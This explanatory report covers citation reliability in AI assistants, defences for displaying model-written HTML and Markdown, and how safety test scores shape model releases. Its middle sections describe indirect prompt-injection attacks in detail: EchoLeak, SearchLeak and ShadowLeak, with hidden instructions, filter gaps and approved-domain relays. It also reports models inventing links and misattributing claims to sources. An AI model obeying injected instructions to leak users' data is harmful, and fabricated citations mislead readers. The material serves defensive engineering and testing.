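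The request to use a broadcaster's material may have made Gemini look worse than it is in ordinary use. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited the broadcaster or another source without a link that supported the attribution. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini gave "key factors, according to CBC News" and listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the wording of the prompt.

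The journalists also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how AI companies had treated their employers' work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products, but a dislike of all four could still have affected the ratings. Each broadcaster then rechecked the problems its journalists had rated significant, which should have removed some unfair ratings. The assistants have since changed. At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

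### Links that don't exist

The simplest citation check is to open the link. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten models and research agents (systems that run many searches and write a long report) from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open. The researchers then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. They counted a page as real but now offline if they found a copy, and as probably invented if they didn't. They classed between 3% and 13% of all links as probably invented.

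Google's research agent gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were probably invented. OpenAI's gave 41, with 3.5% probably invented. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds, but the Wayback Machine has no copy of some real pages, which could make the figures too high.

They also gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works and let the models correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's true share may be higher, because the paper also classes 1.8% of its final links as probably invented. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visitors. It also worked badly with a small model, GPT-5 nano, which kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

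A product can avoid most invented links by not letting the model write web addresses. The search instructions in *CITECHOICE* allow the model to cite only the ID numbers of sources that the search tool returned. The product's software can then turn each number into a link. This prevents the model from citing pages that don't exist, though it can still attach the wrong source to a sentence.

### Links that work but don't support the claim

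Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked what the cited pages said. They had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. Their software matched each sentence to its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are some of the results, for models from late 2025 and early 2026:

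| Model | Link works | Right topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The pages GPT-5.4 links to support fewer than half of its cited claims. But the links work and lead to pages on the right subject, so a reader who clicks on a few may reasonably start to trust the report. Some of the failures may come from the test method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to support. The grader also failed claims it was uncertain about.

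Two models supported a smaller share of their claims when they were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150 per question, and the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers blame information overload, but a model with more material may instead make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, a developer can't fix weak citations by letting the model search for longer.

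The results are a little better for short answers on search pages. At the request of *The New York Times*, Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, used the questions from SimpleQA to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Oumi used a language model to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own checker to judge whether the cited passages supported every claim. About 91% of the overviews in early 2026 were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

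The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports Oumi's tests of the overviews before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, but among the correct ones, the share without full support from the linked sources also rose, from 37% to 56%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble real searches. Wrong reference answers would affect the accuracy figures and the 39%, 37% and 56%, which count only overviews judged correct, but not the claim-by-claim figure of 67%. A more serious weakness is that Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it may have counted a claim as unsupported when another paragraph on the same page supported it. Oumi also had a commercial interest in showing that its checker was useful,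 and it describes checking only 25 accurate overviews by hand.

Lawyers have particular reason to care about such errors because a court may look up every case they cite. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave a wrong or unsupportive source for about a third of their legal claims in the HalluHard tests described earlier.

Some products try to make citations easier to check. Anthropic's citation feature, for example, identifies the exact passage in the source document that a citation refers to, so a reader can compare the model's claim with that passage instead of searching a long report. The passage may still not support what the model wrote.

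### Errors that a grounding check misses

A fully grounded answer can repeat a falsehood in its source. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Perplexity reported as fact a satirical column's claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostile reactions. An entailment checker would probably have passed that sentence because the column supported it. A company that answers only from its own documents can avoid most such sources, but a product that searches the open web needs a way to rank them or exclude the worst.

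Even a company's own documents can contradict each other. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 21 days to 14 and publishes a new policy, but keeps the old one in its files. MiniCheck's rule accepts a sentence if any one document supports it, so the checker would pass both "21 days" and "14 days". Removing outdated documents fixes this more reliably than adjusting the checker.

The same rule can reject a correct answer. If one document gives the price of a phone and another announces a 10% discount for students, neither alone supports a sentence stating the discounted price. *MiniCheck* suggests joining the documents before checking such sentences, although its own tests didn't require this.

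Some research agents use one model to read web pages and take notes and another to write the report from those notes, which adds another place for errors to enter. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) had people judge whether sentences in such reports were faithful to the material the writing model had received, including the notes. A sentence can pass that test even if the note-taking model misread the page. To find the mistake, someone also has to compare the notes with the page.

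Retrieval can also miss the passage an answer needs. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. When Perplexity found no coverage from a Georgian broadcaster of whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A checker should flag that answer, since no retrieved passage supports it. But it can't tell whether "I found nothing" is right, because any article that retrieval missed isn't among the passages it checks.

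The instructions in *CITECHOICE* deal with this by telling the model to search again with better queries, up to three times in a turn, if the first results are insufficient. A company can also test retrieval separately, by asking questions whose answers are in its documents and counting how often the search returns the right passage. If the search returns the right passage for 90 of 100 questions, a model can score 100% for grounding and still leave the other ten unanswered.

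## Scanning generated HTML and Markdown before it is displayed

If someone hides instructions in a document that a chatbot retrieves, the model may follow them and write an answer that sends the reader's private data to a stranger as soon as the browser displays it. A grounding check can miss this because it examines the answer's claims, while the damage comes from its formatting. Several steps between the model and the screen protect against this, and web developers were using most of them long before chatbots existed.

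### From model output to screen

In the Markdown that a model writes, a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading. A label in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets makes a link, and an exclamation mark in front turns the link into an image. Here is an answer from an imaginary recipe site's chatbot, with the addresses shortened:

```
# Pancakes

Whisk <mark>two eggs</mark> into the milk. The batter keeps for a month in the fridge.

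[Full recipe](recipes.example/pancakes)

![Photo](photos.example/pancakes.png)
```

Browsers don't display Markdown as formatted text, so the chat page first converts it to HTML, which labels the parts of a page with tags in angle brackets. For example, `<h1>` starts a heading and `</h1>` ends it. The tags and the text between them form an element. A tag can also have attributes, such as the address of an image. The second line of the recipe already contains an HTML element, `<mark>`, that highlights "two eggs". Standard Markdown allows HTML within the text, and many converters pass the tags through unchanged unless the developer turns the feature off.

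The browser then parses the HTML, separating tags from text and building a tree of elements. It normally fetches images without asking the user. It also runs scripts, which are small programs usually written in JavaScript. A chat page needs scripts to send the user's messages. But unless the developer adds protections, the browser gives a script that the model wrote the same powers as the developer's own.

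### Scripts, images and links

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an outsider's script run in someone else's web page. If the user is logged in, the script can usually do whatever the user can do there, such as read old conversations or change settings. The security company KoreLogic (2024) reported such a flaw in Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface. Open WebUI converted the model's Markdown to HTML and inserted it into the page, and a crafted prompt could lead the model to write an answer that ran JavaScript there. This can also happen without an attacker, since someone learning to program might ask for a sample page with a pop-up message, and a carelessly built interface would run the code instead of showing it.

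Images can leak data through their addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends the website the full address it is requesting, and that websites commonly log these requests. Any data the model has added to an image's address ends up in the log, even if the user clicks nothing and the image doesn't exist.

A link's label doesn't have to match its destination, so "Full recipe" could lead to a fake login page. A link can also leak data, but only if someone clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. A phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and add what it found to a link in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

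### How a document can give instructions

The software behind a chatbot joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one long prompt. The model is trained to follow instructions, but it can't reliably tell which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. Microsoft (2025) describes the danger as the model misinterpreting data as instructions. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts text where the chatbot will retrieve it, rather than entering it into the chat.

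Suppose an employee asks a model to summarize the week's emails, and one email from outside the company contains instructions in white text on a white background. The employee can't see the instructions, but the model receives them. It may then write a correct summary and add an image whose address contains a line from another email.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) warned that any chat interface with access to both private data and untrusted text can leak the private data if it displays Markdown images. Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of leak. An email assistant is of little use without private data or incoming emails, so images are usually the easiest to give up. GitHub did this for Copilot Chat, its programming assistant, by blocking images from untrusted domains.

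A company can also try to detect the hidden instructions with a classifier, but an attacker can keep rewording them and needs only one version to get through. Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine probabilistic defences such as classifiers with deterministic ones, which block a known route every time.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past defences of both kinds. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and its answer included an image whose address contained confidential data.

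Three safeguards should have stopped this:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for hidden instructions | The email read like a request to the employee, not to an AI |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It recognised only one of Markdown's ways of writing a link |
| A rule that the browser could load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request |

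In the last failure, the browser requested the image from the Teams service, which the rule allowed, and the Teams service then requested the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral also mention later changes that strip images and some links from outside content before Copilot reads it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

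EchoLeak stands out mainly for getting past so many safeguards at once. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world attack of its kind on a product in use, which somewhat overstates its novelty and impact. No attacker is known to have used it, and researchers had been demonstrating similar leaks for two years. Microsoft had to restrict images in Bing Chat for the same reason in May 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. Like EchoLeak, the Bing Chat leak needed no click.

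### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its Enterprise Search. The attack started with a link to Microsoft's own website, so filters that block suspicious domains were unlikely to stop it. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. One click was enough to make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and write an image address containing, for example, an email's subject line. Subject lines sometimes include login codes that are still valid.

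Microsoft guarded against HTML in Copilot's answers by wrapping the answer in a code block, which makes the browser show tags as text. But *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the wrapping happened only after Copilot had finished writing. The page displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the safeguard ran.

The browser could load images only from approved domains, but these included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches any image URL it receives, and it passed on the data as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

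Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical and lists it as fully fixed and not exploited. The flaw's CVSS score is only 6.5 because the victim has to click. If no click were needed, the same formula would give 7.5.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that both ways around the safeguards were well-known types of web flaw. The new element was an outsider's ability to use them through instructions to a model. This is fairly encouraging for developers, because established web defences still apply if set up properly.

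### The defences in order

A chat page should run every answer through the same steps before displaying it. The imaginary recipe site's approved list allows paragraphs, bold text, links and images, but links and images must point to the site's own domain, recipes.example.

#### Disable raw HTML

The converter should treat any HTML in the model's answer as ordinary text by escaping it, which means replacing special HTML characters with codes that stand for them. The code for `<` is `&lt;`, which a browser shows as a less-than sign instead of starting a tag. In the recipe, the reader will see the `<mark>` tags around "two eggs". This looks clumsy but is safe. It also preserves answers about HTML, where the reader needs to see the tags.

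Developers should use the Markdown converter's own setting to escape HTML. Escaping the text by hand before conversion can break quotations, which Markdown marks with a greater-than sign, and code samples may show readers `&lt;` instead of a less-than sign.

A page could escape the model's answer and display it without converting the Markdown to HTML. This would be very safe, but the reader would see hash signs and brackets instead of headings and links.

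#### Convert

The converter now turns the Markdown into HTML:

```
<h1>Pancakes</h1>
<p>Whisk &lt;mark&gt;two eggs&lt;/mark&gt; into the milk. The batter keeps for a month in the fridge.</p>
<p><a href="recipes.example/pancakes">Full recipe</a></p>
<p><img src="photos.example/pancakes.png" alt="Photo"></p>
```

The sanitiser has to run after the Markdown is converted to HTML, because the link and the image don't exist as HTML elements until then. An HTML sanitiser run on the original Markdown would have found a `<mark>` tag and some harmless punctuation. It would have passed the punctuation, and the converter would then have turned it into an unchecked link and image. The sanitiser also has to run after any tool that edits the HTML, such as one that colours code samples or turns bare addresses into links, because these edits would otherwise go unchecked too.

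#### Sanitise against an approved list

The sanitiser parses the HTML into a tree, as a browser does, and checks each element and attribute against the approved list. The recipe site doesn't allow top-level headings in chatbot answers, so the sanitiser removes the `<h1>` tags and keeps the word "Pancakes".

A list of approved elements is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the developer doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous element. If browsers add a new element that can run scripts, a list of forbidden elements will let it through until someone updates the list.

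Searching the text for suspicious patterns is weaker still, and EchoLeak shows why. Markdown lets a writer put the address of a link at the end of the text and refer to it by name:

```
See the [full recipe][pancakes].

[pancakes]: recipes.example/pancakes
```

This is a reference-style link, the form that Microsoft's filter missed. After conversion it becomes the same kind of `<a>` element as any other link, so a sanitiser needs only one rule for both. HTML can vary even more. Tags can be in capitals, attributes can come in any order, character codes can replace letters, and browsers silently repair faulty markup. A parser reduces all of this to one tree, so a scanner that checks the tree doesn't need patterns to match every variation.

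Parsing can still go wrong if the sanitiser turns its clean tree back into text, because the browser has to parse that text again and may occasionally read it differently. Researchers have found such flaws even in DOMPurify, a widely used open-source sanitiser. Developers should use an established sanitiser and keep it up to date instead of writing their own.

#### Restrict the addresses

An approved element can still have a harmful address, so the sanitiser has to check those too. It should first reject addresses of types that the site doesn't need, because some tell the browser to run a script instead of opening a page. It then compares the domain with the approved list. The recipe link points to recipes.example and stays. The photo is on another domain, so the sanitiser replaces it with its label:

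```
Pancakes
<p>Whisk &lt;mark&gt;two eggs&lt;/mark&gt; into the milk. The batter keeps for a month in the fridge.</p>
<p><a href="recipes.example/pancakes">Full recipe</a></p>
<p>Photo</p>
```

The photo was harmless, so this is a false positive. A recipe site could reduce such errors by copying the pictures it wants onto its own server. If its server instead fetches any picture the model links to, it becomes the same kind of relay as the Teams and Bing services. The server must fetch only from addresses the developer has approved.

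Approving a whole domain can allow too much, as both Copilot flaws showed. Taler warns that any approved domain could leak data if it fetches addresses that users supply. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends approving a specific path on a domain and checking who controls it. A file-storage service, for example, may keep thousands of customers' files on one domain, and an attacker can be one of those customers.

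Links are harder to restrict because people want chatbots to refer them to other sites. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped displaying links altogether in its assistant Q for Business after a similar flaw. A milder measure is to show a link's real domain next to its label and ask the user before opening the link. This exposes a misleading label, but a user may still miss private data at the end of a long address.

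#### Apply a content security policy

A content security policy, which a website sends to the browser along with a page, lists the sources from which the page may load images, scripts and other content. The browser blocks the rest. If the recipe site's sanitiser had a bug and let the photo through, the browser would still not request it from photos.example.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a policy that forbids everything by default and allows only what the product needs. One of their rules blocks all scripts, which would suit a separate frame that contains only the answer. On the main chat page, however, it would also block the developer's own code. A common alternative is to label each of the developer's scripts with a random value that changes on every visit. The browser then runs only scripts with the right value, which a model can't guess.

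A strict policy can break parts of a site that nobody remembered. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* suggests starting in report-only mode, in which the browser records violations without blocking anything, so the developer can see which images the site uses. The policy doesn't control what an approved server fetches afterwards, and it doesn't generally stop a user from following a link to another site. It therefore can't replace the sanitiser, but it provides a second barrier if the sanitiser fails.

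### Answers that appear as they are written

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes it harder to clean the text before displaying it. SearchLeak worked because the page displayed each piece before cleaning the answer. Taler advises sanitising at the moment of display.

As an answer arrives, the page should keep all the text received so far and put the whole of it through every step at each update. Cleaning each new piece separately can miss an image address that arrives in two halves, neither of which looks like an image, or a reference-style link whose address comes several paragraphs after its label. For a 1,000-token answer that updates every 10 tokens, reprocessing the full text means processing 50,500 tokens in total, about 50 times the length of the answer, but the extra work is small for text this short.

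A simpler method is to show escaped plain text while the model is writing and add the formatting once the answer is complete. The reader sees hash signs and brackets for a few seconds, and the browser requests no images until the sanitiser has processed the full answer.

### Applications that need scripts

Some products let a model build small applications. If a user of the recipe site asks for a calculator that adjusts the ingredients to the number of guests, the answer has to contain a script, and a sanitiser that removed it would break the calculator. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, warns that previews of generated HTML can put their users at risk.

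The usual solution is to run the application in a sandbox, a frame within the page that the browser treats as a separate website. The application can run scripts there, but it can't read the chat, use the visitor's login or change the rest of the page. Developers sometimes undo this protection by accident when they allow the frame both to run scripts and to count as part of the main site, because it can then remove its own restrictions.

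A sandbox keeps the script away from the user's account but doesn't necessarily stop it from sending data over the internet. If the user has typed a list of guests with their allergies into the calculator, a malicious script could send it elsewhere. The frame therefore needs its own content security policy that blocks outside connections. OpenAI runs the applications that ChatGPT creates in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Asking is more flexible than blocking because it allows connections an application needs, such as a weather application contacting a weather service, but it relies on users to recognise a suspicious request.

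### Leaks outside the chat page

Cleaning the displayed page doesn't prevent a leak if a messaging app opens the link itself. Apps such as Slack and Telegram, where chatbots also answer, fetch the page behind any link in a message to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor points out that this sends the same kind of request as a click, so data in a link can leak as soon as the chatbot replies. A company whose chatbot answers through such apps should turn off previews or restrict the addresses allowed in links before sending the message.

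An agent that browses the web can leak data without displaying anything. A flaw called ShadowLeak let hidden instructions in an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research search the user's inbox for sensitive data and send it out by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

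OpenAI has moved towards checking the addresses themselves. In December 2023, ChatGPT started checking whether an image was safe before showing it (Willison, 2023, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). A newer mechanism, Safe Url, is meant to detect when an address would pass information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI compares the address with an independent index of publicly known addresses, because one that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Unlike a list of approved domains, this lets an agent visit sites that nobody has reviewed, but a harmless address missing from the index can also trigger a warning.

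Checks that look for stolen data inside the address are easier to evade. Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging long random-looking strings, because attackers often encode what they steal. But in the SearchLeak demonstration, the stolen subject line was in plain English with underscores between the words, so this check would probably have missed it.

### Testing before release

garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, tests models for many kinds of security flaw. Its web-injection tests send prompts designed to make a model write scripts, or links and images whose addresses contain parts of the conversation. Detectors then search the replies for such markup, and garak reports the share of replies that failed.

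This share measures the model, not the product around it. Suppose a model writes a forbidden image in 20 of 50 attempts. None of the 20 will leak anything on a page that blocks outside images, but all of them will on a page that loads any image. A model that never wrote the image in 50 attempts may still do so occasionally, and one success may be enough for an attacker. garak's detectors also rely largely on patterns, so they can miss markup in an unexpected form.

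The display code is easier to test thoroughly than the model, because it should always do the same thing with the same text. Testers can skip the model and feed the page a fixed collection of answers containing every kind of element, link and image. They should open the results in a real browser and record what it requests, because the text may look clean even if an image has already loaded. The collection should include answers that arrive in small pieces, which might have exposed SearchLeak, and answers that use approved services to fetch other addresses, as in both Copilot flaws. Testers should add a test for each flaw found later.

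A third test covers the whole product. The tester puts a harmless instruction in a document, for example telling the chatbot to include an image from the tester's own server with a made-up code word in the image's address. The tester then asks the chatbot an ordinary question about the document. If the server receives the code word, the product has failed, whichever part was responsible.

There are few published failure rates for display defences. Most of the public evidence consists of individual flaws, which show that a defence can fail but not how often. Reddy and Gujral's paper has a table showing which steps of the EchoLeak attack each of eight defences would stop. They describe the ticks as full coverage "in our tests", but they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments, and they call the table theoretical in its caption. The table is therefore useful as a checklist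 but not as evidence of success rates.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as passing a model's output to other software without enough checking or cleaning. Its central advice is to trust the model no more than any other user, because whoever writes the prompt partly controls the output. A website following this advice would clean the model's output before inserting it into a page, as it would a stranger's comment.

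OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, logs that could reveal an attack, and encoding suited to where the output will be used. For example, escaping angle brackets protects a web page but not a database, where other characters have special functions. The same entry covers models that write database queries or system commands, so a product with a perfect HTML sanitiser could still have the vulnerability it describes.

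Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks. But *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the entry's scope has grown to explicitly include programs that automatically fetch outside content mentioned in a model's output, which is how both Copilot leaks happened.

The lower rank is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. A vote by security practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 incidents for one-quarter, and Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. Incident counts can also mislead. Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The list's explanation is that companies are defending against it.

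The general advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This is sound for markup, since a page can block outside images however cleverly someone has tricked the model.

### Text that passes every step

The cleaned recipe still contains the false claim that pancake batter keeps for a month in the fridge. It keeps for a day or two. A sanitiser checks elements, attributes and addresses, so it leaves the text of an ordinary paragraph unchanged, even if that text is false or insulting.

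Instructions hidden in an email could lead an assistant to tell an employee that their account is locked and that they should phone a number that belongs to a fraudster. A scan for scripts, images or links would find nothing in this answer.

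## How test scores enter the decision to release

A developer can use test scores in three ways when deciding whether to release a model. It can hold back any model that misses a pass mark, compare the new model with the one already in use and judge whether a decline is acceptable, or publish the scores for information and decide on other grounds. The choice matters most when a score gets worse, because only a pass mark determines the response in advance.

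For abuse, gore, sexual content and help with ordinary crimes, the leading developers mostly publish comparisons. When OpenAI opened a public page of safety scores in 2025, it called them "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). OpenAI didn't name the other parts or say how much weight each part had.

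### What each developer publishes

OpenAI gives the most detail. Its system cards list the share of acceptable answers in each category for the new model and several older ones. In September 2026, OpenAI summed up GPT-6 Astra's results as equal to or better than GPT-5.6 Sol's on every safety evaluation. The company tests its models without filters to make sure they meet its "safety bar", but it gives no number for that bar.

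These tests can still change a model before release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the same day it released the model. According to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found a related problem, which it describes in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without filters refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards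 had refused them all along. This is good evidence that a test result changed the product, though neither organisation mentions a pass mark.

OpenAI uses formal thresholds for severe risks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, rather than as pass marks. It can release a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, once those safeguards are in place. Since GPT-6 Astra, the company has also had tests that can block a model from internal use. These check whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions when it acts as an agent, and don't cover abusive text.

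Anthropic also makes release depend on safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because Fable has protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

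Like OpenAI, Anthropic compares a model's scores with its predecessor's. In cybersecurity tests of the company's coding tool, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic called these results mixed. Such a comparison can't show whether the improvement justified the extra refusals. A developer that wanted a rule for release would need to set one limit for malicious requests accepted and another for harmless requests refused.

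Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that even Anthropic's formal risk thresholds depend on judgement. The company gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and then somebody decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have led to a different one. That seems a fair request, because a threshold that nobody can state in advance is easy to move, even for people who are trying to be honest.

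Google assesses severe risks separately from everyday content safety. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model has reached critical capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. For everyday content, Google's model cards have usually reported results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model.

Google hasn't always published its model documentation at launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use in April 2025 when Fortune (2025) reported that it had no model card. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Both claims could be true, but outsiders had no scores to examine in the meantime.

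xAI is the exception, since it has published numerical pass marks. In the August 2025 version of its risk management framework, the company set out to keep its models' answer rate below 1 in 20 on requests they should refuse. It also set a limit of 1 in 2 for dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. An explicit pass mark isn't necessarily a strict one. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would meet the second limit.

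xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a test of refusals that the company had first used for Grok 4, and concludes that the model presents a low risk of malicious use. xAI also states that its safeguards curtail "a majority of the risk". It's hard to know what to make of that phrase, because a safeguard that stopped 51% of harmful requests would fit it as well as one that stopped 99%.

### GPT-5.5 Instant

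OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and has since replaced it. The scores below are shares of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model in the series.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.009 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.927 | 0.957 | +0.030 |
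| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −0.057 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −0.077 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.006 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −0.164* |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −0.051* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −0.035 |

Six of the eight scores were lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.3. The share of answers that broke the gore policy more than doubled, from 13.3% to 29.7%. It rose from 14.3% to 19.4% for sexual content and from 9.6% to 17.3% for hate.

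OpenAI acknowledged the two significant declines and said it had added a system-level safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. It also added protections that restrict sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. The company said the test prompts are hard, so failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use, and that its gore policy covers only graphic or gratuitous description. Help with violence belongs to another category, where the score rose slightly.

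This is a reasonable defence of the release, but it has gaps. The table shows results for the model without its safeguards, so a reader can't tell how much of the decline the safeguards offset. The protections for minors depend on OpenAI guessing a user's age correctly. OpenAI described no extra safeguard against gore for adults. It also described none against hate, where the decline was larger than for sexual content but not significant.

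OpenAI also relied on evidence from live use. In simulated conversations, the score for avoiding emotional reliance on the chatbot fell from 0.995 to 0.963, which was not significant. The company then found no increase in bad responses about emotional reliance, self-harm or mental health in online experiments. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. A trial with real users covers situations that test writers didn't think of, but users may be the first to encounter a new failure.

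Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. The score for sexual content involving minors fell at every release, from 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.908, 0.845 and finally 0.810, so the share of unacceptable answers rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. The last drop was not significant, so a rule against significant declines would have allowed it. A fixed minimum of 0.9 would have flagged the problem at GPT-5.3.

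Gore scores worsened again in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585 for the family's three models, compared with 0.800 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI noted the exception, referred again to its protections for under-18s, and released all three. It evidently doesn't treat the gore score as a hard limit on what adults can see.

### What a significance test can show

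OpenAI compared the two Instant models with an exact paired McNemar test. Both models answer the same prompts, so neither is given a harder set. The test uses only the prompts on which one model's answer was acceptable and the other's was not, because the rest don't help to decide which model is safer.

Let $b$ be the number of prompts where the old model's answer was acceptable and the new one's wasn't, and $c$ the number where the reverse happened. If the models were equally safe, each changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

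$$p = \min\left(1,\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right)$$

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Here are two imaginary comparisons on 100 prompts, in both of which the score falls from 0.90 to 0.82:

| | Became unacceptable ($b$) | Became acceptable ($c$) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few verdicts changed | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Many verdicts changed | 18 | 10 | 0.19 |

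The net decline is eight prompts each time, but only the first decline is statistically significant. When many verdicts change in both directions, a difference of eight could easily be due to chance.

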